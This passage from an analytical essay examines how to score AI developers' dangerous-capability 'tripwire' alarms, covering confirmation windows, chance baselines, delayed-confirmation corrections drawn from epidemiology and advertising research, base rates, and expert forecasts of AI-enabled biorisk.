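They then tested the system on the months after April 1995, treating an estimated crisis probability above 25% as an alarm. A crisis followed 31 of the 83 alarms, a precision of 37%. A crisis also followed 24% of the months without an alarm, so the alarms were informative but far from reliable. The evidence is weaker than 83 alarms would suggest, because neighbouring months share most of the same window and often the same crisis.

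### A short window misses, a long one flatters

The comparison with months without an alarm is important because some alarms will be "confirmed" by coincidence. Suppose that harms serious enough to qualify occur at an average rate of λ a year, whether or not anyone has raised an alarm. If they occur independently and the rate is constant, the chance that at least one occurs within w years is

1 − e^(−λw)

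At 0.3 harms a year, a worthless tripwire would have 26% of its alarms confirmed with a one-year window, 45% with two years and 78% with five. So 50% precision would be good with a one-year window but bad with a five-year window.

A short window has the opposite fault of counting correct alarms as false. Suppose six of ten alarms warn of harms that do come through the capability, 3, 8, 14, 20, 30 and 50 months after the alarm. A one-year window includes two of the six harms. A five-year window includes all six, but by then coincidental harms will have confirmed most of the other four alarms as well. The next table combines the two effects, using the same background rate of 0.3 a year.

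| Window | Genuine confirmations | Expected precision | Precision by chance alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 of 10 | 41% | 26% | 15 points |
| 2 years | 4 of 10 | 67% | 45% | 22 points |
| 3 years | 5 of 10 | 80% | 59% | 20 points |
| 5 years | 6 of 10 | 91% | 78% | 13 points |

The best window here is two years, where the difference from chance is greatest, even though precision keeps rising and is highest at five years. The best window would change with different delays or a different background rate, but beyond some point, waiting longer usually adds more coincidences than genuine confirmations.

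The comparison is less certain when there are few alarms. Suppose three of five alarms are confirmed within two years, for a precision of 60%. Five worthless alarms would do at least that well about 41% of the time, even if each were confirmed independently of the others. In practice, several alarms may be awaiting confirmation at once, and one large coincidental harm could confirm them all.

The background rate also depends on what counts as harm. If the scorer accepts minor incidents that happen twice a year, a worthless tripwire will be confirmed 86% of the time within a year. A definition that requires both serious damage and evidence that the attacker used the named capability allows a longer window, because fewer unrelated events can meet it.

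A constant rate can also be too easy a benchmark when events follow a seasonal pattern or a trend. In the vineyard, a forecast based only on how often risk episodes had begun in each calendar month caught six of the eight episodes in the test year. Two more elaborate models, also given only the date, caught seven. Dimitrovski and colleagues found that models using only weather data did much worse. Compared with a constant rate, the system's warnings might have looked skillful just because mildew is seasonal. For AI, the equivalent pattern would be a trend. If harms become more common every year, a tripwire has to do better than a forecast that simply extends the trend.

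### When newer models arrive inside the window

Unlike a patient followed for eight hours after an alarm, an AI model may be obsolete long before a two-year window closes. If some measure of capability doubles every four months, it doubles six times in that window, and the best models at the end score 64 times as high as the best at the beginning.

Suppose a developer raises a cyber alarm about model A, and 22 months later criminals use a rival's much newer model, B, to shut down a power grid. The attack is good evidence for the alarm if the developer claimed that someone could soon do serious harm with this kind of capability. It is poor evidence if the claim was that A itself was dangerous, since B may have succeeded through abilities that A never had.

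Counting harm from any later model as confirmation of an alarm is simple, and investigators don't have to establish exactly which model an attacker used. But this rule makes an alarm very hard to prove false. As long as capability keeps growing, nearly every dangerous ability a developer names will eventually lead to some harm, even if the model that set off the alarm was years away from being able to cause it.

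Counting only harm from model A avoids this problem but misses some true alarms. Attackers who could have used A may prefer B because it is better or cheaper. Most people will also have stopped using A well before the two years are up, so the later months of the window add little evidence unless the developer has published A's weights so people can keep running it.

A compromise is to test whether model A would have been enough for the attack. If the developer has kept model A, investigators could give it the same task in a closed test environment, with the tools the attackers had. Success would support the original alarm even though the attackers used model B. Failure would suggest that the harm should be matched to a later alarm, or counted as a miss if nobody raised one. The test is imperfect, because the targets may have been patched and a capable attacker might have got more out of model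 A than the testers do. Investigators could not run such a test for a biological attack, so the scorer would have to report that case as uncertain.

Fast growth in harms also makes an alarm more likely to be confirmed by chance. If harms start at 0.3 a year and the rate doubles annually, a worthless tripwire has a 35% chance of confirmation within one year, compared with 26% at a constant rate. Within two years the chance is 73%, compared with 45%. A scorer who took the background rate from the years before the alarm would therefore overrate the tripwire, and the error would grow with longer windows. A better method is to compare models that set off an alarm with models released at about the same time that did not. Berg and Pattillo made this kind of comparison with months.

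Both effects favour a shorter window than the historical cases of slow discovery suggest. No length solves the problem completely. One year is too short for many biological harms to be discovered, and five years is long enough for an alarm about almost any capability to come true through some other model.

### One window, several, or one for each type of harm

The simplest policy is to use the same waiting period for every tripwire. This makes alarms easy to compare and leaves little room to argue for exceptions, but a break-in that comes to light in 14 weeks gets the same waiting period as a covert biological attack that takes years to trace.

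A separate window for each type of harm fits the delays better. It need not allow more coincidences, because the chance level depends on how often the harm occurs multiplied by the length of the window. If qualifying cyber harms occur 0.3 times a year and biological ones 0.05 times a year (both figures are invented), a ten-month window for cyber harms and a five-year window for biological harms give the same chance level, about 22%. Rare harms can therefore have long windows without allowing many coincidences. The drawback is that each type will have only a handful of alarms, and averaging their scores would mix precision measured over ten months with precision measured over five years.

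The scorer can also report the result at several windows, for example one, two and five years, with the chance level beside each, to show whether the verdict depends on the window's length. If precision is well above chance at every window, the choice of window hardly matters. If it is above chance only at five years, the alarms may have been early, or later models may have caused the harm. The one-year figures are also available while the longer windows are still open.

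Reporting results for several windows lets each side quote the one that supports its view. The vineyard study by Dimitrovski and colleagues dealt with this by naming three to seven days as the main window and treating one to three days and five to ten days as checks. They ran the checks after settling the main configuration and did not use the results to change it. The same arrangement would work for tripwires, with one main window for each type of harm and results for the other lengths published alongside.

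### Fixing the rule in advance

If the window isn't fixed before a harm occurs, people can choose a length that gives the result they want. Suppose a qualifying harm occurs 13 months after an alarm. A critic can argue for a one-year window, which makes the alarm false, and a defender can argue for 18 months, which makes it correct. Neither length is unreasonable. A defender who can keep extending the window never has to concede that the alarm was false, because if coincidental harms occur at any constant rate above zero, the chance that the window includes one approaches 100% as it gets longer.

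Research on currency crises shows that a model can fit past crises and still fail to predict later ones. Berg and Pattillo examined three models whose creators had reported success in explaining past crises. They warned that, with so few crises and so many possible indicators, researchers could easily find a combination that fitted the past by accident. When they applied the models to 1997, two of the three gave no useful forecasts.

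The definition of the event can also shift as data is added. Edison counted a crisis whenever her index of pressure on a currency rose more than 2.5 standard deviations above its average. On data up to April 1995, Malaysia had had five crises. When she added data up to the end of 1999, the turmoil of 1997 raised the standard deviation so much that the five earlier crises no longer met the threshold and only the one in 1997 remained. Any signal that had correctly preceded one of the five would have become a false alarm. Defining harm as "an unusually severe attack" might create the same problem, which a fixed threshold in deaths or dollars would avoid.

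For a cyber tripwire, a developer or an outside scorer could publish a rule like this on the day of the alarm (the numbers are only illustrative):

- The window opens on the day of the developer's first public declaration, precautionary or not, and closes 24 months later.
- A harm counts if it causes at least $100 million in damage and a public investigation finds that the attackers relied on the capability named in the tripwire.
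- The harm must occur within the 24 months, and the investigation must report within a further six.
- If the attackers used a later model, the harm counts only if tests show that the original model could have done the same work.
- The scorer lists harms up to three months late separately and does not count them as confirmations.
- The scorer also publishes results at 12 and 60 months, each with a chance level calculated by a method fixed in advance.

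Someone will probably find a flaw in any such rule after the first surprising case. The scorer can then correct the rule for future alarms, but not for existing ones.

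## How delay distorts precision, recall and false-alarm rates

A rule fixed on the day of an alarm determines how to score it when its window closes, perhaps two years later. People will want a score before then, and the easiest one to produce counts only the harms confirmed so far. This treats every alarm still awaiting confirmation as false. The size of the error depends on how long confirmations take, so a scorer who knows the delay can correct for it.

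Statisticians call this problem right-censoring. Observation stops before the event happens, so all we know about the delay is that it is longer than the time we have watched. The same problem occurs early in an epidemic, when many patients are still ill, and in advertising, where someone may click on an advert today and buy the product next week. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) formalises the advertising case by treating a click that will lead to a purchase as mislabelled until the purchase happens. Researchers in both fields have developed corrections that tripwire scorers can use.

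### The 40 models after one year

In the 40-model example, harm eventually follows four of the ten alarms and two of the 30 models without one. Suppose that all 40 models came out on the same day, and that the delay before a harm comes to light follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 18 months. Then, with w in months,

F(w) = 1 − e^(−w/18)

Under an exponential delay, a harm that has stayed hidden for three years is as likely to surface next month as one that has stayed hidden for three weeks. Nobody has shown that AI harms behave like this, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple. F(12) is 49%, so after a year about half of the eventual confirmations have arrived. On average, the table then looks like this:

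| | Harm confirmed by month 12 | Nothing confirmed yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1.95 | 8.05 | 10 |
| No alarm | 0.97 | 29.03 | 30 |
| Total | 2.92 | 37.08 | 40 |

Anyone who reads the middle column as "no harm followed" gets the scores below.

| Score | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 11% | 19% | 29% | 39% | 40% |
| Recall | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
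| False-alarm rate | 23% | 22% | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| False-alarm ratio | 89% | 81% | 71% | 61% | 60% |
| Base rate | 4% | 7% | 11% | 14% | 15% |

Delay distorts precision most because its denominator, the ten alarms, is known on the first day, while its numerator, the number of alarms confirmed correct, grows slowly. Apparent precision is true precision multiplied by F, so after a year it is 40% × 0.49 = 19%.

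Delay leaves recall unchanged only if harms come to light equally late with and without an alarm. Recall is the share of confirmed harms that had an alarm, so an equal delay reduces the number with an alarm and the total in the same proportion. The delays won't be equal if investigators look harder after an alarm.

Delay raises the apparent false-alarm rate a little. After a year, about three of the six harmful models still look harmless, and two of those three set off an alarm. Only 18% of the truly harmless models did, so counting those three as harmless raises the rate to 22%. The rate can't go above 25%, its value on the first day, when every model looks harmless and the rate is the share of all models that set off an alarm. If the tripwire were no better than chance, delay would not change the rate.

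Under the same assumption of equal delays, the delay multiplies both precision and the base rate by F, so their ratio is 2.7 in every column, apart from rounding. A scorer can therefore say that harm was 2.7 times as common after an alarm as among models in general, even without knowing how long confirmations take.

All these figures are averages, and with only four true alarms, actual results can differ widely from them by chance. After a year, there is a 7% chance that none of the four has been confirmed and a 29% chance that at least three have.

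### Counting only the settled alarms

Excluding open alarms to keep them from lowering precision overcorrects, because an alarm can be confirmed at any time but usually can't be refuted until its window closes. Suppose ten alarms are one year into a two-year window and two have been confirmed. Only those two are settled, so precision is 100%, as it would be even for a worthless tripwire.

The bias is harder to spot when the alarms have different ages. Suppose developers raise one alarm a month for three years, with the same delays and the same eventual precision of 40%. Under a two-year window the correct score is 29%, because some confirmations arrive too late to count. At the end of the third year, the 12 alarms more than two years old have all settled, on average 3.5 of them as true. Of the 24 younger alarms, only those confirmed early have settled, on average 4.3. The precision among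 settled alarms is therefore 7.8 out of 16.3, or 48%.

Epidemiologists sometimes do the same thing on purpose. *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections* divided deaths by deaths plus recoveries among hospital patients in Wuhan in January 2020. Four patients had died and 25 had recovered, so the estimated risk of death was 14%, with a 95% interval from 3.9% to 32%. The method works tolerably if hospitals report recoveries about as quickly as deaths, but the paper warns that it will overestimate the risk if they don't. According to *A novel comprehensive metric to assess effectiveness of COVID-19 testing*, some countries, including the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, did not report recoveries at all. For them, the formula gives a fatality rate of 100%. A tripwire has the same problem until its first windows close, because no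 alarm can be counted as false before then unless tests show that the model never had the capability.

Advertisers handle this by separating real negatives from "fake negatives". *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction* (2022) counts a click as a real negative only after a long attribution window has passed without a purchase. A click whose purchase comes late is a fake negative until the purchase arrives, when it goes back into the training data with a positive label.

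The simplest remedy for tripwires is to score only alarms whose windows have closed, and to ignore early confirmations of alarms whose windows are still open. In the example, that leaves 3.5 out of 12, the correct 29%. Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015) list the equivalent rule for epidemics in *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*, and point out that it may leave hardly any cases to count early on.

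### When alarms keep multiplying

If developers stopped raising alarms, naive precision would climb towards the true value within a few years. It may not climb if the number of alarms keeps growing, because new alarms arrive faster than old ones can be confirmed.

Suppose the number of alarms grows exponentially at rate r. The share of alarms with age a is then proportional to e^(−ra), and averaging F over those ages gives, for exponential delays with mean T,

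apparent precision = true precision × 1 / (1 + rT)

If alarms double every six months, r is 0.116 a month. With T = 18 months, rT is 2.08 and the factor is 0.32, so a true precision of 40% looks like 13%. The naive score stays at 13% as long as this growth continues, because about half of all alarms are always less than six months old. When growth slows, the score will rise even if the tripwires have not improved.

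Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, derived this factor for the case fatality ratio in epidemics, which is the share of diagnosed patients who die. A patient corresponds to an alarm and a death to a confirmation. Lipsitch and colleagues give a rougher version for a fixed delay. If deaths enter the records three weeks after cases and the epidemic doubles every two weeks, the naive ratio is too low by a factor of 2^(3/2), about 2.8.

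Fixed and exponential delays give quite different results when the delay is long compared with the doubling time. A fixed delay of 18 months covers three doublings, so the naive precision would be an eighth of the true one, or 5%, compared with 13% for exponential delays. Exponential delays lower precision less because many of them are short. *Delay-Adjusted Age-Specific COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates in a High Testing Setting* gives a formula for the cases in between, (1 + rTv²)^(−1/v²), where v is the standard deviation of the delay divided by its mean. An exponential delay has v = 1, and at v = 0.5 the apparent precision would be about 7.5%. A scorer therefore needs to know how much delays vary as well as their average length.

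### Dividing by the confirmations that are due

The main correction used early in an epidemic replaces the number of cases with the number whose outcome is due. For n alarms with ages a₁ to aₙ, of which K have been confirmed, it is

estimated precision = K / [F(a₁) + F(a₂) + … + F(aₙ)]

*A novel method to monitor COVID-19 fatality rate in real-time* writes Nishiura and colleagues' estimator in this form, with daily case counts in place of single alarms. For tripwires the steps are:

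1. Write down the age of every alarm, whether or not anyone has confirmed it.
2. For each age, work out F, the share of eventual confirmations that should have arrived by then.
3. Add up those shares.
4. Divide the number of confirmations by the sum.

Suppose ten alarms have the following ages and two have been confirmed.

| Age | Alarms | F(age) | Alarms × F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 4 | 0.74 | 2.95 |
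| 12 months | 3 | 0.49 | 1.46 |
| 6 months | 3 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Total | 10 | | 5.26 |

The naive precision is 2/10, or 20%. The corrected estimate of the share of alarms that will ever be confirmed is 2/5.26, or 38%. Multiplying this by F(24) gives an estimated 28% confirmed within two years.

The same division corrects the other scores. In the 40-model table, dividing the 1.95 confirmed alarms and 0.97 confirmed misses by 0.49 recovers the original four true alarms and two misses. Subtracting these from the row totals gives six false alarms and 28 correct silences, so the false-alarm rate is again 18%.

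Nishiura and colleagues tested their method on the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, assuming exponential delays with a mean of 35.9 days. Using data up to 27 March, they estimated that 18.1% of patients would die, with a 95% interval from 10.5% to 28.1%. The final figure was 17.2% (302 of 1,755). But their estimates from the first days of the outbreak were too high. Ge and Sun (2020), in *Estimation of Coronavirus Disease Case-Fatality Risk in Real Time*, simulated three ways of calculating the fatality risk of Covid-19 and found all three biased early in the outbreak.

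Ten alarms are also far fewer than the cases in an outbreak, so the precision estimate remains uncertain even after the correction removes the bias from the delay. If we follow Nishiura and colleagues and treat the two confirmations as two successes in 5.26 trials, the 95% interval for precision runs from about 8% to 78%.

### Weights and bounds

Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting doesn't require assuming a delay distribution. It gives a confirmation more weight when fewer alarms have been observed long enough to reveal one that late. In the example, suppose the confirmations came 9 and 20 months after their alarms. Seven of the ten alarms are at least 9 months old, so the first confirmation gets a weight of 10/7. Only four are at least 20 months old, so the second gets 10/4. The weights sum to about 3.9, and dividing by ten alarms gives an estimated 39% confirmed within 24 months.

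For this, the scorer needs only the alarms' ages, which are on record. But the method gives no information about delays longer than the oldest alarm's age, and it assumes that older and newer alarms are alike. It is also unstable with few cases. If the later confirmation had come after four months instead of 20, its weight would have been one and the estimate 24%. Lipsitch and colleagues describe a variant that takes the weights from an assumed delay distribution, and warn that it is biased if the distribution is wrong.

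Survival analysis offers related methods. *Methods for Estimating the Case Fatality Ratio* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, 2005) adapts the Kaplan–Meier procedure, the standard way of handling incomplete follow-up, to patients who may either die or recover. Much of the benefit of this adaptation depends on knowing when patients recover, and alarms have no equivalent of a recovery date.

Precision can be bounded without any assumptions about the delay. The lower bound counts every open alarm as false, and the upper bound counts every open alarm as true. If the window is two years and the nine-month confirmation belongs to one of the 12-month-old alarms, then two of the ten alarms in the example are true, three have expired and five are open, so final precision must be between 20% and 70%. This range is wide, but anyone can check it, and it can only narrow as windows close.

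The bounds on recall and the false-alarm rate are nearly useless, because harm could still be confirmed for models without an alarm too. Suppose that one year into a two-year window, harm has followed two of ten alarms and has also occurred in one of 30 models without an alarm. Final recall could be anywhere from 6% to 91%, and the final false-alarm rate anywhere from zero to 100%.

When nothing has been confirmed yet, the corrected estimate is zero whatever the delay, which is not very informative. Nishiura and colleagues instead calculate the highest fatality ratio that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no deaths. For alarms it is

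highest plausible precision = 1 − 0.05^(1/S)

where S is the sum of F over the alarms' ages. Ten alarms that have all gone a year without confirmation give S = 4.87 and an upper limit of 46%. So someone who says "ten alarms, a year, and no harm" has not shown that the tripwire is worse than the one in the 40-model example, whose precision was 40%.

### If the assumed delay is wrong

Dividing by F works only if F is right. In the 40-model example, the naive precision after a year was 19%. The next table corrects that figure for different mean delays.

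| Assumed mean delay | F(12 months) | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 86% | 23% |
| 12 months | 63% | 31% |
| 18 months | 49% | 40% |
| 24 months | 39% | 49% |
| 36 months | 28% | 69% |
| 60 months | 18% | 107% |

If the mean delay is 36 months, the same data imply a precision of 69% instead of 40%. The last row is impossible, so either delays are shorter than it assumes or, by chance, more harms than usual surfaced early. The mean delay could still be anything up to about 55 months, so precision could be anywhere from 19% to 100%.

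Nishiura and colleagues had the same difficulty with swine flu in 2009. By 1 May the United States had two deaths among 399 confirmed cases, a naive ratio of 0.5%. Two deaths were too few to estimate the delay distribution, so the researchers used one from earlier influenza data and got 1.23%. When they varied its mean and spread, the estimate ranged from 0.81% to 4.48%. In Canada it ranged only from 0.16% to 0.22%, because fewer patients had fallen ill recently. Estimates for alarms also depend less on the assumed delay as the alarms get older. Three years after the alarms in the 40-model example, the gap between the estimates assuming 18 and 36 months would be 15 percentage points, down from 29, and after five years it would be eight.

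Estimating the delay only from confirmations that have already arrived makes it look too short, because slower ones are still missing. If the true mean is 18 months and the scorer has watched for 12, the average delay among confirmed alarms will be only 5.3 months. Putting 5.3 months into the formula gives a precision of 22%, which barely corrects for the delay. The raw data on hospital deaths used in *Estimating the infection and case fatality ratio for coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* gave a mean delay of 8.6 days, which became 13 days after an adjustment for patients whose outcome was still unknown. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* notes that ignoring this effect tends to bias the fatality ratio downwards.

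That adjustment works when there are enough cases to show the shape of the distribution, and a few alarms are not enough. The average delay among confirmations in the first year would be 5.7 months if the true mean were 36 months, and 5.3 months if it were 18. Nobody could distinguish the two means with two confirmations, or with 20, yet the 36-month mean gives a precision of 69% and the 18-month mean gives 40%.

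### What research on late labels found

Advertisers have enough data to estimate the delay and the purchase rate together. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) traces this work to a model that assumed exponential delays. Some later methods give more weight to purchases already seen and less to clicks that haven't led to a purchase but still might. Others use older clicks, whose labels are assumed to be final, to correct the rest.

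Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, studied how many examples a program needs to learn from labels that arrive late and stop arriving after a fixed window. One experiment used logs of about 16 million clicks from the advertising company Criteo, with delays of up to 30 days. Gaikwad measured how much an observer knows about whether a click will ever lead to a purchase, given only whether a purchase has arrived yet. Complete knowledge would be about 0.53 nats, a unit of information. The observer had 0.24 nats with a 12-hour window and 0.52 with a 30-day window.

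A classifier trained naively on the labels available within a short window did only slightly worse than one trained on the eventual labels. The gap was about two points of AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random buyer above a random non-buyer. It disappeared with a 30-day window, and censoring weights reduced it at shorter windows. This offers limited reassurance about tripwires because AUC depends only on the ranking. A delay that halves every estimated probability doesn't change the ranking, just as it didn't change the 67% recall, but it can make precision wrong by half.

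Gaikwad's starting point, that silence is informative, does apply here. In the 40-model example, an alarm has a 40% chance of being true on the day a developer raises it. If no harm has come to light after a year, the chance falls to 25%, and after two years to 15%. At the one-year mark, a scorer could therefore count each open alarm as a quarter of a true one instead of as false. The eight alarms still open would then add about two true alarms to the total, which brings precision back to 40%.

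In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) evaluate classifiers by counting each unlabeled case as a fraction, taken from the classifier's own calibrated probability, until the label arrives and replaces it. They point out that if most labels take longer to arrive than the evaluation window, the score consists only of the classifier's estimate of its own performance.

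Filling in missing confirmations with a classifier's own scores can badly distort its measured performance. Prati and de Faria tested this method on card-fraud records in which only a tenth of the flagged transactions were checked. When they filled the gaps with the classifier's uncalibrated scores, its F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, came out at 0.95, but the true value was 0.01. The classifier had flagged those transactions because it scored them as likely fraud, so using the same scores to fill the gaps made its flags look correct. A developer's stated probability that its alarm is right would be an equally poor substitute for confirmation.

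They also simulated one run in which harmful cases got their labels after 60 steps and harmless ones after five. Recall on the labelled cases was 0.86, when the true value was 0.71, but a single run is weak evidence. In 200 runs of another simulation with similar delays, the uncorrected recall was almost exactly right on average. This fits the 40-model example, where recall stayed at 67% as long as all harms were equally late. The correction made the average recall in those 200 runs 0.055 too high, so correcting a score that isn't biased can make it less accurate.

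In simulations where some labels never arrived, inverse-probability weights left an average error in recall of only −0.03, but the results varied about five times as much as those of the fractional method, so any single run was unreliable. On the fraud records, in a setting where the score was effectively based on 1.7 frauds, the average error was −0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.41. Prati and de Faria also knew the exact probability that each label would arrive, because they had simulated the process.

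A scorer with ten alarms has a sample much closer in size to the 1.7 frauds than to the 16 million clicks, and has no complete record to check against. Criteo's logs contain every purchase within the 30 days, so Gaikwad could compare each method with the final outcomes. Tripwire alarms date from 2025 and 2026, so nobody has yet been able to observe a delay much longer than a year and a half. Gaikwad's guarantees also assume that the learner already knows the probability of each missing label. Gaikwad leaves open how to estimate that probability from censored data, as well as the theory of delays with a long tail. A few biological cases discovered after a decade would produce such a tail.

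Clicks on adverts are also numerous and similar, whereas alarms come from a few developers and concern different capabilities, and one investigation may confirm several at once. New reporting laws could shorten the delay partway through the record. F covers only the confirmations that will eventually come, so the naive score and every corrected score omit harms that nobody ever traces to AI.

With so few alarms, the scorer can publish the whole list, including each alarm's age and status, alongside estimates that assume different mean delays, such as 12, 18 and 36 months. A reader who thinks the delays are longer can then recalculate the estimates.

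## Base rates and what an alarm should make one believe

Correcting for delay gives an estimate of how many past alarms will eventually prove right. Interpreting a new alarm also requires knowing how likely the danger was beforehand. That likelihood depends on two rates that people often merge: the share of models developers test that have the capability, and how often serious harm follows once a model has it.

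### How many models have the capability

Suppose a test sets off an alarm for 90% of the models that have a capability and for 10% of those that lack it. The 90% is the test's recall, which doctors call sensitivity, and the 10% is its false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a model has the capability once the alarm has gone off:

P(capability | alarm) = s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

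Here p is the share of tested models that have the capability, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate.

For example, if ten of 1,000 models have the capability, the test catches nine of them. It also goes off for 99 of the 990 models that lack it, so only nine of the 108 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. The next table repeats the calculation for higher base rates.

| Models with the capability | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Silent models that have it anyway |
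|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 450 | 50 | 90% | 10% |

The test is the same in every row, so an alarm always multiplies the odds that a model has the capability by s/f, which is nine here. Odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, and even odds become 9 to 1.

So as models improve and more of those tested have the capability, an alarm from the same test is more likely to be correct, but a result of no alarm is less likely to be. When half of all tested models have the capability, one in ten of those that raise no alarm has it.

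In biology the base rate has probably risen quickly. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks. Over that period the best score more than quadrupled on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in complex laboratory procedures. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. These results show the direction of the base rate but not its level, because a model that answers such questions well may still give a novice little practical help.

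The calculation also assumes that the test's error rates stay fixed, but they may change. When many models are just short of the capability, more of them will pass by luck or by recalling the answers. If the false-alarm rate rose to 30% by the time half of all models had the capability, an alarm would be right 75% of the time instead of 90%.

The base rate also depends on which models are counted. Including many small, harmless ones would lower it and make an alarm about a developer's newest flagship look doubtful, even though nothing about the flagship had changed. A better starting point for the flagship is the base rate among comparable models, such as those that came just after a near miss on the same test.

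A precautionary alarm should usually raise someone's confidence that a model has the capability less than an alarm from a stricter test would. Suppose precautionary alarms catch 99% of the models that have the capability but also flag half of those that don't. An alarm then about doubles the odds that the model has the capability, so someone who began at 50% should move to 66%, compared with 90% for the stricter test.

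### What forecasters expect to follow

There are no confirmed cases of AI-assisted epidemics, so nobody can count how often they follow a biological capability. The available figures are estimates from surveys. The largest such study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in forecasting tournaments. According to TIME, the survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025.

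The researchers asked each participant for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change in 13 scenarios, each supposing that AI had reached a certain result on an evaluation by early 2026. The median expert gave 0.3% without any scenario. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and it rose by a similar amount in several other scenarios.

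The experts were well qualified to judge the biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that 78% had a doctorate and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. They were much worse at judging AI. Most participants thought that a model would not match the virologists until after 2030, but o3 already matched them when the researchers ran the comparison in April 2025.

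Small differences between the scenarios seem to mean little. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. That is lower than the 1.5% for a good score on a written test, although making the virus is far closer to causing an epidemic. Some experts may have read the test score as a sign of much broader abilities.

The bars on the institute's chart show the uncertainty of the median, not the spread of the answers. The median of a large group can be fairly stable even when its members disagree widely. In a later survey by the same institute, 77 forecasters answered almost the same question about 2028, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

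The experts and the generalists gave similar results in the 2025 study, but they had been further apart in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that the generalists put the risk of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen at 0.8%, while the biological-risk experts put it at 3%. For natural pathogens, the generalists gave the higher estimate, 1% against 0.85%. Only seven of those experts answered, too few to show whether specialists in general are more worried.

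Suppose that the annual risk is 1.5% if the model has the capability and 0.3% if it doesn't, and that no other model already has that capability.

| Belief in the capability before the alarm | After the alarm | Annual risk before | Annual risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.31% | 0.40% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.42% | 0.90% |
| 50% | 90% | 0.90% | 1.38% |

Even in the last row, where the alarm is very probably right, a listener should expect almost 99 years out of 100 to pass without an epidemic of this size. If a rival's model already has the capability and people can use it, most of the increase in risk has already happened, so the new alarm indicates little additional risk.

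### Righetti's model

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks the same jump from capability to harm into steps that readers can dispute separately. The model covers only "lone wolves", meaning up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, who cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. It multiplies six quantities:

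deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with suitable education and enough money.
- L is the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory.
- O is the share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles outside one, such as avoiding detection.
- R is the share who would try in a given year.
- E is the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

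Righetti compares today's baseline with a future in which AI passes two tests and nobody adds new safeguards. In the first test, a randomised trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make an influenza virus within three months. In the second, a panel of judges rates attack plans made with AI help as satisfactory.

| | Baseline | Both tests passed |
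|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with a PhD who could make the virus (of 150,000) | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates who could (of 20 million) | 1% | 11% |
| People who could and would get past the obstacles | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual chance of a lone-wolf epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90% interval for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

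The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic grows only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are not biologists, and Righetti thinks non-biologists are much less likely to try. The model assumes that about 0.3 biologists per million attempt it in a year, compared with 0.06 graduates per million even with AI's help.

Righetti estimates from past terrorist plots and the 2025 survey that about a third of people who spend a month on such a project would still be working on it after three months, and about 8% after a year. A beginner today succeeds mostly by persisting for a year or more. AI would therefore raise the risk much only if it helped people succeed within the first three to six months, before most of them give up.

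The 14,000 expected deaths a year are an average, and nearly all years would have none. In the rare year with an epidemic, the central estimate is 2.5 million deaths. A scorer therefore can't confirm the model by looking for 14,000 deaths each year.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and made their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti's 1.0% and the survey's 1.5% measure different events and share evidence, so they don't independently support each other. Righetti was one of the survey's researchers and used its answers to set some of the model's inputs. Those answers differed by several orders of magnitude on how many people could make a virus.

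### The forecasters and the wet-lab trial

Forecasts about a laboratory trial can already be checked, unlike forecasts about an epidemic in 2028. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome of the trial of 153 novices before anyone had told them the result. The same 77 people gave the widely varying answers about epidemics.

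| Predicted share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
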